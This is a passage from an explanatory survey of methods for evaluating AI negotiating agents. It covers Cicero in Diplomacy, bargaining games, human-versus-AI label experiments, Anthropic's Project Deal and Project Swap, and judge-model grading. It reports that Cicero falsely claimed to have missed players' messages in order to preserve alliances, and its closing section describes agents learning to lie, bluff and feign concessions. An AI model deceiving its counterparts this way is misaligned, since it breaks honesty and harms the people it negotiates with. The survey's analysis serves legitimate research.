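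Records of human games suggest that talk is useful. *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy* linked eight conversational tactics, including discussing moves, building rapport and apologising, to supply centres gained in the same game year. All eight correlated positively with gains, from 0.13 for sharing personal thoughts to 0.24 for discussing moves, though even the strongest accounts for less than 6% of the variation. Part of the correlation may arise because players who are doing well have more allies and more plans to discuss. However, eventual winners used the tactics more than losers with the same number of centres, which makes this less likely to be the full explanation.

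The persuasion measure would miss one way Cicero used conversation. Markus Zijlstra, an expert player who helped develop Cicero, recalled in *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) that it often stopped writing to a player once it had settled on a plan that player would dislike. Its draft messages were honest about the plan, and the filter that estimated their strategic value rejected them all. On the next turn, Cicero would often apologise and claim that it had not seen the player's message in time. Players often accepted the excuse and kept working with Cicero, which by then had a better position. The trick worked less well when Cicero repeated it with the same person.

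The excuse didn't change any planned moves, but it could save an alliance. It would have been little use in the games among copies, because Cicero's planner evaluates other players by what they stand to gain. Zijlstra's account is one developer's recollection and doesn't include how often the excuse worked, but it describes a plausible way for Cicero's messages to have earned points against human players that the ablation could not detect.

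A win in Diplomacy reflects a player's moves and messages together, so Cicero's record does not show how much its messages contributed. They may have added ten points to its score, or they may only have spared it the penalty for silence. The difference matters if such an agent is to be used elsewhere. An agent that buys freight has no armies to make up for a weak argument, so its results depend on its offers and its words, and Cicero's victories are poor evidence of how well it would do that job.

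## Tests with people at the table or behind the agents

Simple markets and bargaining games test an agent's bargaining more directly than Diplomacy does. People can take part in these tests in two ways. They can negotiate with the agent themselves, which shows how people respond to it. They may take offence at an offer, refuse a good one, or treat the agent differently because it is a machine. They can also have an agent negotiate for them and then live with the deal it makes, which lets the evaluator find out whether the deal was worth having.

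### Equal totals in a chip-trading game

*Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (Qian, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared people with language models in a three-player trading game. The game used chips in two, three or four colours, and each player started with ten of each. A green chip was worth $0.50 to everyone. For every other colour, each player had a private value between $0.10 and $1.00. Players took turns offering chips of one colour for chips of another, and the other two accepted or declined. If both accepted, the software picked one at random to trade with. Players could not talk, so the game tested only their offers.

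The researchers had 216 people play 144 games for money. They then gave the same starting positions to groups of three identical agents, which were either GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro or a purpose-built Bayesian program. The Bayesian program started with every set of values the other players might have, ruled out those that didn't fit their decisions, and proposed the trade with the highest expected gain for itself.

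The score was the group's total gain as a percentage of the largest total possible without leaving anyone worse off. In the three-colour game, people scored 59% and GPT-4o scored 62%. Across all versions, the Bayesian program scored 74–80% and Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 42–45%.

GPT-4o and the human players traded very differently to reach these similar totals. People mostly offered about as many chips as they asked for, and other players often rejected their offers. The language models tended to offer more chips than they requested, sometimes five for one, and proposed many trades that would earn them little or lose them money. Other copies of the same model usually accepted. Because the models gave chips away early, they often could not make a better trade later.

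The group's total also doesn't show who benefited. If Ana values blue chips at $0.20 each and gives ten to Ben, who values them at $0.90 each, the total rises by $7 even though Ana loses $2.

- If Ben pays ten green chips, Ana gains $3.00 and Ben gains $4.00.
- If Ben pays five green chips, Ana gains $0.50 and Ben gains $6.50.

The total is $7.00 either way. In a group of copies, an overgenerous agent gets back some of what it gives away. Among people, its principal could end up in Ana's position in the second trade. Qian and colleagues never put people and models in the same group, so their results can't show whether this would happen. They suggest that people who notice that a model concedes easily may bargain harder against it, and that frequent dealings with greedy programs could weaken people's habit of making fair offers.

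The researchers interpret the even trades as a sign of fairness norms, which is plausible because the players were anonymous strangers with little reason to fear a bad reputation. But a five-for-five swap is also easy to work out, and it rarely splits the gains equally when the players value the chips differently. In a survey after the games, 112 responses mentioned maximising profit and 56 mentioned collaboration.

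Both language models date from May 2024, and newer ones don't necessarily share their generosity. In the Yale study, for example, o3 bargained hard.

### What people do when they think they face a machine

*Strategic Tradeoffs* leaves open how people bargain with an AI. *Personality engineering with AI agents* describes the evidence as mixed, with some studies finding strong similarities to negotiation between people and others finding important differences. Such comparisons are hard to interpret because replacing a person with an AI changes both how the counterpart behaves and what people believe about it. Two large experiments from 2026 studied the effect of belief separately.

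In *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining*, Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri (2026) had 2,234 people bargain in groups of three over how to divide 12 points. Any two players could agree on a division and leave the third with nothing. Each group played ten rounds. Every player was a person, but the screen labelled each opponent "Human" or "AI". Players did not know their own label. This reverses the deception in Cicero's league, where people took a machine for a person.

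In groups with both labels, players labelled AI earned £0.725 per round and players labelled Human earned £0.879, so the AI label cost about 18%. As with the bargaining programs of 2017, these averages are roughly the share of rounds in which a player was part of the deal times the average payoff in those rounds:

- AI label: 0.835 × £0.873 = £0.73
- Human label: 0.882 × £0.996 = £0.88

Godazgar and colleagues attribute 71% of the gap to worse terms and 29% to exclusion from deals, so an evaluator who looked only at agreement rates would have missed most of the penalty. The penalty began with the opening offers. When players labelled Human faced one opponent of each kind, they offered an average of 3.3 points to the Human and 2.4 to the AI. Players labelled AI offered 3.2 to the Human and 2.6 to the AI. The gap in earnings did not clearly shrink over the ten rounds, even though the players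 labelled AI were people and played like people.

Some groups read that the AI was acting on behalf of a human. This made little difference. The penalty was £0.148 per round, compared with £0.160 for an AI acting independently, although the data are also consistent with a modest effect. Someone who sends an agent to bargain with people may therefore lose part of what its skill earns them simply because it is an AI.

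Ferraz and Houf (2026), in *Opposite effects of human and optimising-machine labels on escalation*, separated belief from behaviour more completely. Their 1,395 participants took part in an auction rather than a negotiation. Two players bid for a prize of 100 points. The higher bidder won the prize, but both players paid their final bids. A player who has bid 95 against 100 loses 95 by stopping but only 5 by winning at 105, so the bidding can climb past the value of the prize.

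Before playing, participants read that their opponent was, or might be, a human, an AI trained to imitate humans or an AI trained to play optimally. Some read only that they faced "an opponent" or "an AI". The actual opponent was another participant or one of two small neural networks, and always matched the description. The researchers could vary the description without lying by saying, for example, that the opponent was "one of two types with equal probability".

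When people knew nothing about their opponent and faced a human, the median price was 56.2 points. Ferraz and Houf estimated how much each change added or subtracted:

| Change | Effect on median price |
|---|---|
| Told that the opponent was or might be human | +6.7 |
| Told that it was or might be an AI trained to play optimally | −8.8 |
| Actually facing either neural network | −9.3 |

These estimates imply a median of 62.9 for people who expected and faced a human, and 38.1 for people who expected and faced the optimising AI. The descriptions account for 15.5 points of this 24.8-point gap, but a researcher who compared only those two groups might attribute all of it to the way the AI played.

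Calling the opponent "an AI", with no further detail, had no detectable effect compared with saying nothing. This is consistent with the 18% penalty, because Godazgar and colleagues compared an AI label with a Human label. The two games also reward different behaviour. In the auction, a player gains if the opponent bids less, so a reputation as a strong machine could be an advantage.

Neither experiment had people bargain in words with a language model, but Ferraz and Houf's design would work for that too. An evaluator could have people negotiate with either an agent or a person, and randomly vary what they are told about the other side. The description should match what people will see when the agent is in use.

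### Project Deal

In December 2025 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, set up a market in which agents traded its employees' belongings. *Project Deal* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that 69 volunteers from the company's San Francisco office each received a budget of $100. Claude interviewed each volunteer for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how their agent should behave, and the answers shaped the agent's instructions. The agents then posted listings, haggled and closed deals on Slack, the chat system the company uses, without consulting the volunteers.

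The company ran four versions of the market in parallel, with the same people and belongings. In two, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then a frontier model. In the other two, each participant had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model, instead. Only one market, an all-Opus one, was real. Its agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, from over 500 listed items, and the participants later met to hand over the goods. They learned which market was real only after answering a survey about all four.

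Random assignment makes the comparison between models informative, because only chance could give the participants with Opus more desirable items or more sensible prices. Many participants also had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, so Anthropic could compare the same person's results with each model. The same person completed an average of 2.07 more deals with Opus than with Haiku (p = 0.001). An item was also about 7 percentage points more likely to sell when Opus offered it, but this result narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.057).

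Comparing prices requires a further step, because a snowboard costs more than a bag of ping-pong balls whoever sells it. Here it helped that the same item could sell in several markets. In one of them, Opus sold a broken folding bike for $65. In another, Haiku sold the same bike to the same buyer for $38. Anthropic's analysis of all 782 sales can be written as

price = item + market + a × (Opus seller) + b × (Opus buyer) + chance.

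"Item" is the item's usual price, and "market" adjusts for prices being generally higher or lower in one of the four markets. Each bracket is 1 if that side used Opus and 0 if it used Haiku. Subtracting the price of one sale of the bike from that of another removes the item term, so the bike's value can't be mistaken for the agent's skill. The all-Opus markets help establish each item's usual price, though they don't compare the two models.

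Anthropic estimated that Opus sold the same item for $2.68 more than Haiku and bought it for $2.45 less. Both effects were statistically significant, and each is more than a tenth of the mean price of $20.05. Raw averages would have exaggerated the buyer's effect. Opus sellers got an average of $24.18 from Haiku buyers and $18.63 from Opus buyers. This $5.55 difference is more than twice the $2.45 estimate for the same item, probably in part because the two groups bought different things.

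The coin toss decided who had which agent, but not which sales went through. As Anthropic points out, the price effects may be overstated if Opus was better at finding good opportunities. Finding them also benefits the principal, but it is a different skill from haggling. The agents also competed with one another, so some of Opus's extra deals may have come at the expense of Haiku agents. The figure of 2.07 measures Opus's advantage in a mixed market, and people would not necessarily make two more deals each if everyone upgraded.

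### Whether the principals noticed

Participants rated each deal's fairness from 1 to 7, where 1 and 7 meant unfair to opposite parties and 4 was the midpoint. The averages were 4.05 for Opus and 4.06 for Haiku. These averages could hide a disadvantage if the ends of the scale meant unfair to the buyer and unfair to the seller, because a weak agent's bad purchases and bad sales would cancel out. Satisfaction ratings don't have this problem, and they were only 0.2 points higher for Opus on a seven-point scale, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

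Participants also ranked the four bundles of purchases and sales that their agents produced. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred the Opus result and 11 the Haiku result. Anthropic concludes that people with the weaker agent didn't seem to notice their disadvantage.

The ranking is weak evidence for that conclusion. With only 28 people, at least 20 would have had to prefer Opus for the result to be significant at the usual 5% level. The true share who would prefer Opus could be anywhere from about 40% to nearly 80%, so it is quite possible that most people would notice some difference. They were also ranking whole bundles, so their rankings reflect both whether the agent bought the right things and how well it haggled over prices. Someone who badly wanted a particular item may care more about getting it than about saving $2.45.

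Instructions seemed to matter less than the model. Sellers who told their agents to bargain aggressively got about $6 more per item, but they had also started by asking for about $26 more. After Anthropic adjusted for this, the effect shrank to around $1 and was no longer statistically significant. Aggressive buyers did not pay less. However, people chose their own instructions, so this part of the study was not randomized. The result also contrasts with the MIT competition, where agents differed only in their prompts and the prompts had large effects, possibly because the competition's entrants wrote and practised entire strategies, while Anthropic's volunteers mostly expressed a preference in a short interview.

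### Project Swap and what an agent knows about its principal

In Project Deal, one participant's agent bought him a snowboard identical to one he already owned. The choice matched his taste, but the agent evidently had no information about what he already had. Negotiating a lower price would not have corrected that mistake.

In September 2026, Anthropic published Project Swap, a more controlled market designed partly to study this problem. Employees in six offices each brought a book to give away and had a five-minute chat with Claude about what they liked to read. Their agents then traded the books with one another. Each participant also ranked ten books, so the researchers could compare the agent's estimate of their taste with their own ranking.

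Ten books form 45 pairs, and for each pair the researchers could check whether the agent and its principal preferred the same book. Agent and principal agreed on 61% of pairs, or about 27 of the 45. Anthropic considers this surprisingly good for such a short chat, but guessing would give 50%, so the agents still missed much of what their principals preferred.

Suppose a participant ranks three books A, B, C, but the agent negotiating for them has the order as B, A, C. The agent starts with C, turns down an offer of A and bargains skilfully until it gets B. That is the best result on the agent's list, but the participant would rather have had A. Another agent might have the right order but bargain so badly that it never trades C away. Neither participant gets their favourite book, the first because the agent had their preferences wrong and the second because it negotiated poorly. An evaluator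 who has each participant's own ranking can tell these failures apart by scoring the trades against both that ranking and the agent's.

Anthropic also re-ran every trading floor dozens of times with different models and instructions. The people, their books and their stated tastes stayed the same, so any consistent change in the results must have come from whatever the researchers altered. They needed many runs because the outcome of a single market depends partly on luck, such as which agents approach each other first. The participants' rankings can be used to score each run, so nobody has to come back to judge the new results.

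The agents traded well given what they knew, and the market fell short mainly because they lacked information about the people they represented. As in Project Deal, the choice of model affected negotiating results more than the instructions did. But changing the model doesn't completely isolate the effect of haggling, because a stronger model may also learn more from the same chat. To measure directly how much the missing information hurt results, an evaluator could give the agents the participants' true rankings and run the market again, much as TERMS-Bench reveals the counterpart's private facts.

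An agent can know what its principal wants and still fail to deliver it. Stanford HAI describes a simulated sale in which a buyer hoped to spend $500 on an iPhone that normally cost $1,000. The agent negotiated the price down to $900 and bought it. The same research found that sellers with weaker agents made up to 14% less profit than they did when the agents were equally capable, which is consistent with Opus's advantage over Haiku.

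### Friendly colleagues and a single family of models

The principals in Anthropic's experiments were real, but they were volunteers who worked for the company that made the agents, and they were trading with colleagues. One asked to come across as "nice and not a haggler" for that reason. Strangers might have given harsher instructions and been less willing to forgive a bad deal. That could increase Opus's advantage if Haiku conceded even more under pressure, or reduce it if Haiku walked away from more bad deals.

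The stakes were also low. Few people would look closely at a loss of two or three dollars on a second-hand item, especially when Anthropic had given them the money. With a salary or a year's rent at stake, people would be more likely to compare offers and notice a weak agent. They would also have more reason to manipulate the other side's agent, as one entrant in the MIT competition tried to do with its fake system instruction. Anthropic acknowledges that its market was not especially competitive or adversarial.

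Claude models represented both sides of every deal in Project Deal, and agents that share habits may cooperate unusually well, as copies of DORA did in Diplomacy. When one agent offered $3 for 19 ping-pong balls as a gift to itself, the seller's agent expressed delight that they were going to "a fellow Claude". An agent from another company, or a person, might have asked for more. Repeating the experiment with models from several developers would show how much of the result depends on shared habits.

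### Corporate deals

Companies negotiate over much larger sums, but a completed deal is weak evidence of an agent's skill unless there is something to compare it with. The Business Times' *AI agents in bond market arrive with a stealthy Microsoft trade* reports that agents for Microsoft and the bank BNY negotiated a trade in US Treasury securities and agreed on a price, which humans then approved. Microsoft had told its agent what terms would be acceptable. The companies describe the trade as the first of its kind. It shows that agents can complete such a transaction, but the report doesn't include a price that a human trader got for the same trade.

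Purchasing departments have started by using AI negotiators for non-critical purchases, as Herold, Heller and colleagues (2025) describe in *Brave new procurement deals*, a study that the Dutch procurement association Nevi partly funded. MIT Center for Transportation & Logistics' *How AI Is Reshaping Supplier Negotiations*, which draws on more than six years of research with large companies, cites a forecast by the consultancy Gartner that half of all companies will use AI tools to help negotiate supplier contracts by 2027. The forecast is only about adoption, and companies may adopt a tool to save staff time even if it gets slightly worse terms.

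The choice of purchases also complicates comparisons with human buyers. If agents handle office supplies while experienced staff negotiate for scarce components, the two groups' average savings will differ even if they bargain equally well. A company could solve this by randomly assigning similar suppliers to an agent or a human buyer. It would also need to count the suppliers who refuse to deal with a machine and include the cost of replacing them.

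## Why ratings of transcripts diverge from results

A company can grade saved conversations much faster than it can run a randomised trial with its suppliers. Developers therefore often use grades to compare negotiating agents, and sometimes to train them. But high grades don't guarantee that an agent will negotiate well with real suppliers.

### Human-likeness and profit on Craigslist

He, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Decoupling Strategy and Generation in Negotiation Dialogues*, measured both ratings and results. They first collected CraigslistBargain, 6,682 dialogues in which Mechanical Turk workers haggled over goods from real Craigslist advertisements. Both players saw the listing price, and the buyer also had a private target of 50%, 70% or 90% of that price.

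A buyer's utility was 1 at the buyer's private target price, a seller's was 1 at the listing price, and both were 0 at the midpoint. In one dialogue, a television was listed at $275 and the buyer's target was $192, so the midpoint was $233.50. The players agreed on $225, which gave the buyer a utility of 8.50/41.50, or about 0.2, and the seller −0.2. The buyer also got free delivery, but the utility scores didn't include it.

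Some programs wrote messages word by word. Others first chose a move, such as proposing $150, and then looked up a suitable sentence in the human dialogues. The researchers first trained both kinds to imitate people, then trained copies for high utility, for fairness (equal utilities) or for long conversations. Another program combined imitation with hand-written price rules, such as splitting the difference.

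New workers chatted with a program or another person, then rated from 1 to 5 whether their partner had shown reasonable human behaviour.

| Negotiator | Human-likeness | Utility in completed deals | Agreement rate | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 4.3 | −0.07 | 91% | −0.15 |
| Imitation with price rules (moves) | 3.6 | 0.23 | 75% | −0.08 |
| Imitation (moves) | 3.3 | 0.06 | 84% | −0.11 |
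| Imitation (words) | 3.0 | −0.32 | 75% | −0.49 |
| Trained for length (moves) | 3.0 | 0.89 | 40% | −0.24 |
| Trained for fairness (moves) | 3.0 | −0.28 | 68% | −0.51 |
| Trained for utility (moves) | 2.8 | 1.00 | 22% | −0.56 |
| Trained for length (words) | 1.9 | −0.79 | 85% | −0.82 |
| Trained for fairness (words) | 1.8 | −0.62 | 75% | −0.72 |
| Trained for utility (words) | 1.7 | 1.00 | 31% | −0.38 |

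The utilities evidently leave out failed negotiations, because a program that failed 69% of the time could not otherwise have averaged 1.00. The overall score adds the failures back at −1 each, the penalty used in training:

overall score = agreement rate × utility − failure rate.

A utility of −1 is also what a buyer gets by paying the full listing price.

The two programs trained for utility bargained best in completed deals, but one of them had the lowest human-likeness rating of all. It almost always opened with "i can pick it up" and then offered its target price. Three sentences made up 81.6% of everything it wrote. This was poor conversation, but the people who reached a deal with it did so at its target price.

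When failed negotiations count toward the score, ratings and results agree much better. The program with price rules had the highest rating of any program and the best overall score. If the penalty for a failed negotiation is less than about half a point, however, the move-based program trained for length overtakes it, despite a human-likeness rating of only 3.0.

The programs trained for fairness reached less fair deals than move-based imitation did. The average gap between the two sides' utilities was 0.56 and 1.24 for those programs, compared with 0.12 for move-based imitation.

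He et al. repeated the test with the books, hats and balls of the 2017 experiment, and the best bargainer was clearly not the most human-like. The word-based program trained for fairness averaged 5.7 points, slightly more than people (5.5) and the program with price rules (5.2), but its human-likeness rating was 3.2, against 4.6 for people and 4.2 for the program with rules. It tended to make a reasonable offer that its partner accepted immediately, so it earned points without much conversation. The paper gives no error margins for the points, so the program's lead over people may be due to chance.

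### What the parties wanted

The Craigslist raters had just bargained with the partner they were rating, so they knew their own goals and had experienced the partner's stubbornness firsthand. An outside reader has to infer each side's goals from its messages.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Mind or Message?*, tested how well a language model can do this. They had models from two families negotiate job offers and supplier contracts with five issues each. Every issue had five possible settlements, giving 5⁵ = 3,125 possible deals. Each side had a private table of points, so the researchers could calculate the value of every deal. On one of the five issues, both sides wanted the same settlement and only had to notice that they agreed.

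The models reached agreement in 154 of 160 negotiations, but only one deal was Pareto-optimal. In 76.6% of deals, the parties missed the best settlement on the issue where they wanted the same thing. On both measures, the models did no better than choosing at random among the deals both sides would accept. They did slightly better on total value, losing 20.5% of what was available, compared with 24.1% for random choice.

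A model then read the transcripts and answered questions about one party's hidden values. It picked that party's top priority correctly about half the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Its estimates of the reservation value were off by about 23 points on a 100-point scale. A model that had taken part as a negotiator did no better than one reading as an outsider. The model's stated confidence was nearly the same whether it was right or wrong.

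The outside reader got some answers right by projecting its own preferences. In one test, Li and colleagues gave it a points table of its own and left the transcript unchanged. It correctly named the party's top priority 66.6% of the time when its table matched the party's, and 51.6% of the time when its table had the opposite priorities. A judge model that sees only the agent's payoffs could make the same mistake, praising the agent for winning an issue the counterpart hardly cared about or for giving up something the counterpart didn't want.

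Li and colleagues argue that their transcripts would satisfy anyone who read them, but they had no one grade the transcripts. A single model answered all the questions about hidden values. A better reader might recover more, but no reader can recover what the parties never revealed. A grader with both points tables could calculate the value of the deal without judging the conversation.

### Grades for good writing

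A grader may also reward good writing even if it doesn't improve the deal. Li and colleagues found a small effect of this kind when they rewrote one party's messages in an assertive or accommodating tone but kept the offers the same. The reader correctly identified that party's top priority 52.5% of the time with the assertive tone and 47.2% with the accommodating one. Tone mattered only about a third as much as the reader's own points table.

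The effect can be larger when developers train an agent to please a judge. Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2023) created *SOTOPIA*, a role-playing environment in which characters with private goals haggle, make plans or argue. In one scenario, a buyer wants a chair for $80 and the seller wants $90. GPT-4 grades each character on seven dimensions: goal completion, believability, knowledge gained, secrets kept, relationships, social rules and financial benefit.

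The researchers compared GPT-4's grades with those of human readers on 200 conversations. When language models played the characters, the correlation was 0.71 for goal completion, 0.62 for financial benefit and 0.22 for keeping secrets. When people played them, it was 0.78 for goal completion but only 0.34 for financial benefit. When GPT-4 disagreed with the human readers, it tended to give higher grades.

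These correlations show how far a judge model can replace human readers, which is useful if the readers' ratings are accurate. But the readers were also grading transcripts. They even rated financial benefit by impression, on a scale from −5 to 5, although it could have been measured directly from the price of the chair.

A follow-up, *SOTOPIA-π* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2024), used GPT-4's grades to train Mistral-7B, a small open model. The model first imitated conversations in which GPT-4 had played the characters and earned high grades for goal completion, then learned from its own best-graded conversations. On 14 hard scenarios, the average grades for goal completion, out of 10, were as follows.

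| Grader | Trained model | GPT-4 as the agent |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 5.71 | 5.89 |
| Human readers | 4.29 | 5.25 |

GPT-4 graded the small trained model almost as high as itself, but human readers graded the small model nearly a full point below GPT-4. GPT-4's grades were higher than the human grades for both agents, by 1.42 points for the trained model and 0.64 for GPT-4, and the gap between GPT-4's grades and human grades widened as training went on. Human readers also graded the trained model above the original Mistral-7B, so the training did help. But Wang and colleagues would have greatly overestimated the model's progress if they had relied on the same judge they used to train it.

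A judge may favour its own model's style even without such training. *PROMEDIATE* (Liu, Sarrafzadeh and colleagues, 2025) simulated negotiations between several parties, with an AI mediator that could step in when talks stalled. GPT-4.1 graded the mediator's interventions from 1 to 5 and estimated how far the parties moved towards consensus. In one scenario, the paper compared three models as mediators.

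| Mediator | Grade for interventions | Rise in consensus |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 4.84 | 9.0 points |
| o4-mini | 3.87 | 9.3 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.79 | 4.7 points |

GPT-4.1 graded itself almost a full point higher than o4-mini, although the parties moved slightly closer together with o4-mini as mediator. It graded o4-mini and Claude Sonnet 4 almost equally, although consensus rose twice as much with o4-mini as with Claude Sonnet 4. A single scenario isn't enough to show that GPT-4.1 was biased towards itself, and its interventions may have been better in ways that the consensus measure didn't capture. But the grades were a poor guide to which mediators brought the parties together.

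Graders may also favour a negotiator for the same behaviour that reduces its share of the gains. *PieArena* had judge models score each agent's reputation from 0 to 1 after reading its negotiations. Agents with a better reputation than their opponent tended to get a smaller share. The average scores of different models ranged only from about 0.55 to 0.65, and a reputation lead of that size, about 0.1, corresponded to a share about 2 percentage points smaller.

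Agents gave up little to earn a good reputation, and they could still bargain hard. GPT-5 had one of the two highest reputation scores and still took 60.3% of the gains when it negotiated a property price with business students who had just finished a negotiation course.

### Replies that nobody observed

A reader can't judge whether a message was the best one available without knowing how the counterpart would have answered the alternatives. For example, the experts who rated Cicero compared the full system's messages with those of two simpler versions, one given only the conversation and one also given the board position.

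| Version | Consistent with the board | Consistent with the plan | High quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 61.9% | 76.2% | 20.6% |
| With board position | 84.1% | 83.3% | 29.4% |
| With board position and planned moves (Cicero) | 87.3% | 92.9% | 37.3% |

The two consistency columns are good evidence of what they measure, since the experts could see the board and the plan. They show that giving the language model the planned moves made it much better at expressing them.

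The experts graded messages written for 126 situations from old human games, so no opponent ever received the messages. They rated 37.3% of them notably better than an average player's, but nobody knows whether those messages would have won more support than the rest. The experts were also members of the research team, and they had picked the situations for being interesting, so the percentages may not apply to routine messages. They rated the messages before filtering, which would have removed some of the bad ones.

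Brown and colleagues tested Cicero's value filter in a similar way. In 127 situations, experts compared a message the filter had accepted with one it had rejected. When they had a preference, they chose the accepted message 62% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance, so they agreed somewhat with the filter about which messages were wise. But the filter relied on a model of how people respond and the experts on their own experience, so the test couldn't show which was right in the other 38% of cases, where they disagreed.

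*ASTRA* (2025), a more recent example of rating single messages, had six experts score a negotiating agent's replies on a four-point scale for "strategicness", meaning how well an offer served the agent's aim of getting the best outcome. Each score is again a bargaining expert's forecast of how the counterpart will respond.

To test the forecasts, an evaluator could randomly send real players one of two candidate messages and record what they do next. Suppose one kind of suggestion changes 11% of listeners' moves, about Cicero's success rate with people, and another changes 15%. The evaluator would need about 1,100 suggestions of each kind for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Cicero sent 5,277 messages in its 40 league games. If 8% of them tried to change a player's move, as in the later 24-game study, Cicero made about 420 suggestions. At that rate, the test would take about 200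 games, whereas detecting small differences in final score would take thousands.

Even the principals in a negotiation rarely learn what would have happened otherwise. Project Deal's participants gave Opus and Haiku almost identical fairness ratings, although Opus got better prices, because nobody had shown them what price the other model would have got for the same item.

### Single messages and long relationships

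Negotiators often meet again, so a message may affect later meetings as well as the current one. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that Cicero considered how its messages would affect the current turn's moves, but not how they would affect relationships over the course of the game. The experts who rated its messages one at a time had the same limitation. For example, a grader would probably not have seen brilliant strategy in Cicero's excuse that it had missed an ally's message, but by one developer's account the excuse often kept an alliance going.

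In the mediation experiment, Liu and colleagues measured how fast the parties moved towards consensus in the five turns before and after each intervention. The correlation between an intervention's grade and the improvement in speed was 0.01, so well-graded interventions helped about as much as poorly graded ones.

The researchers suggest that some parties were too entrenched to respond to even an excellent suggestion. They also point out that a good mediator may have to bring a hidden disagreement into the open, which lowers consensus at first but makes a lasting agreement possible. If so, the grades may have been right and the five-turn window may have been too short.

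There are also statistical reasons to be cautious about this result. Average grades in the main experiments were all between 4.2 and 4.5 out of 5, and so little variation makes a strong correlation hard to detect. Changes over five turns are noisy, and GPT-4.1 both estimated the consensus and gave the grades. The result is still a reason not to use such grades to choose individual interventions, because the grades would need to predict which ones help.

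### Predicting results from a conversation

Conversations still contain some information about results. In *Thin Slices of Negotiation* (2007), Curhan and Pentland partly predicted how well people did in a simulated job negotiation from features of their speech in the first five minutes, such as how much each person spoke and whether one echoed the other's manner of speaking. The tactics that correlated with gains in human Diplomacy games, described earlier, suggest that written messages also contain such information.

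A predictor of this kind differs from an ordinary judge because researchers fit it to known results. If lively talk goes with bad deals, the predictor will score it lower, whereas a judge who has never seen the results may keep rewarding it. An evaluator could build a similar predictor for AI agents from a few hundred negotiations with known payoffs, then test it on new agents and opponents.

Training an agent on the predictions would still be risky. People who speak more early on may do well because they are confident and well prepared, in which case an agent that merely sends more messages wouldn't gain the same advantage.

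Judges can also agree with measured results when the transcript contains most of what determines those results. In *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (2026), a judge model read pairs of dialogues and chose the better one for the buyer, considering the outcome, the budget and the product's features. It chose the researchers' buyer over one rival method about 85% of the time on average, and their own utility measure also favoured that buyer. The judge could compare the final price with the budget without having to guess how the seller would have reacted to a different offer.

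This kind of agreement supports using a judge to compare finished deals when software can't easily extract the terms. If the terms are already structured, calculating each deal's value is simpler and more reliable.

### When a rating is the right measure

Ratings are well suited to questions about the text. A reader can check whether an agent insulted someone, revealed its principal's limit, broke a rule or contradicted its own plan. Lies are harder to spot, as a later section explains. These faults matter even when they don't affect the score. In PieArena, Grok-3's calculations were correct only 15.3% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Flash's 12.0%, yet both models had middling results. A principal would want to know about those errors before using either model on a complicated contract.

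Ratings are also appropriate when the counterpart's experience is part of the goal. *Everyone is unique* (2026) describes DebtGPT, a debt-collection agent trained to recover money and to give debtors a better experience. The amount recovered doesn't measure whether the agent treated people decently. The researchers had a judge model and five people score the same 200 dialogues for experience, and nearly 73% of the model's scores were within one standard deviation of the human scores.

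Negotiators are usually the best people to rate their own experience of a negotiation. Researchers use a questionnaire called the Subjective Value Inventory, which *Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation* (2026) describes as covering the terms of the deal, the negotiator's feelings of competence, the fairness of the process, and trust and rapport with the other side. The version in *How Does Cognitive Bias Affect Large Language Models?* (2025) includes questions about whether negotiators lost face and whether their counterpart listened to their concerns.

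Outside raters are a poor substitute for the negotiators themselves on subjective questions such as satisfaction. *Simulating Dispute Mediation with LLM-Based Agents for Legal Research* (2025) had legal experts and language models score mediation cases for satisfaction, consensus and the risk of litigation. On satisfaction, the most subjective of the three, the best model's agreement with the experts had a kappa of only 0.358, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. In the MIT competition, a model's questionnaire answers also matched people's only loosely.

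A counterpart's rating can also capture future value that the price of one deal leaves out. Suppose a buyer's agent can bargain gently and save $500 on a contract, or bargain hard and save $600. If the supplier is 90% likely to renew after gentle bargaining and 60% likely after hard bargaining, and a renewal is worth another $600 to the buyer, the totals are

- gentle: $500 + 0.9 × $600 = $1,040,
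- hard: $600 + 0.6 × $600 = $960.

A score based on the first contract would favour the hard bargainer, while the supplier would probably rate the gentle one higher and, in this case, be right. *The Objective Value of Subjective Value*, a multi-round study cited in *Personality engineering with AI agents*, offers some evidence of such effects. It found that people who felt better about a first negotiation did better in a second.

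How much a negotiator gains from a counterpart's goodwill depends on how often they meet. Someone selling a used car to a stranger may gain nothing from it, but a manufacturer that buys from the same suppliers every year could gain a lot. The manufacturer can check whether suppliers' ratings of its agent predict which of them renew, and on what terms.

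## How agents trained to win learn to deceive

A negotiator can earn a good score, and sometimes a good rating too, by misleading its counterpart. Deception takes several forms, and people object to some more than others. A seller whose goods cost 40 could mislead a buyer by

- lying, for example by inventing a rival buyer who has offered 75,
- breaking a commitment, for example by promising the goods for Friday and then sending them to someone else,
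- withholding information, for example by not mentioning a scratch,
- bluffing about its limits, for example by claiming that it can't go below 70.

Before counting deceptions, an evaluator has to decide which kinds matter in the job the agent will do. Bluffs are false statements, but experienced bargainers expect them and discount them. They also expect each other to keep their reservation values private. Buyers are less forgiving of false claims about the goods, and US law prohibits deceptive sales practices under Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) uses as its standard for sales pitches. In Diplomacy, breaking promises is a normal part of the game.

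### A concession that cost nothing

The goal-driven bargaining programs of 2017 sometimes feigned interest in a worthless item so that giving it up looked like a concession. In an example from Lewis and colleagues, the RL+rollouts program and a human player divided four books, two hats and a ball.

| Player | Each book | Each hat | Ball |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Human | 1 | 2 | 2 |

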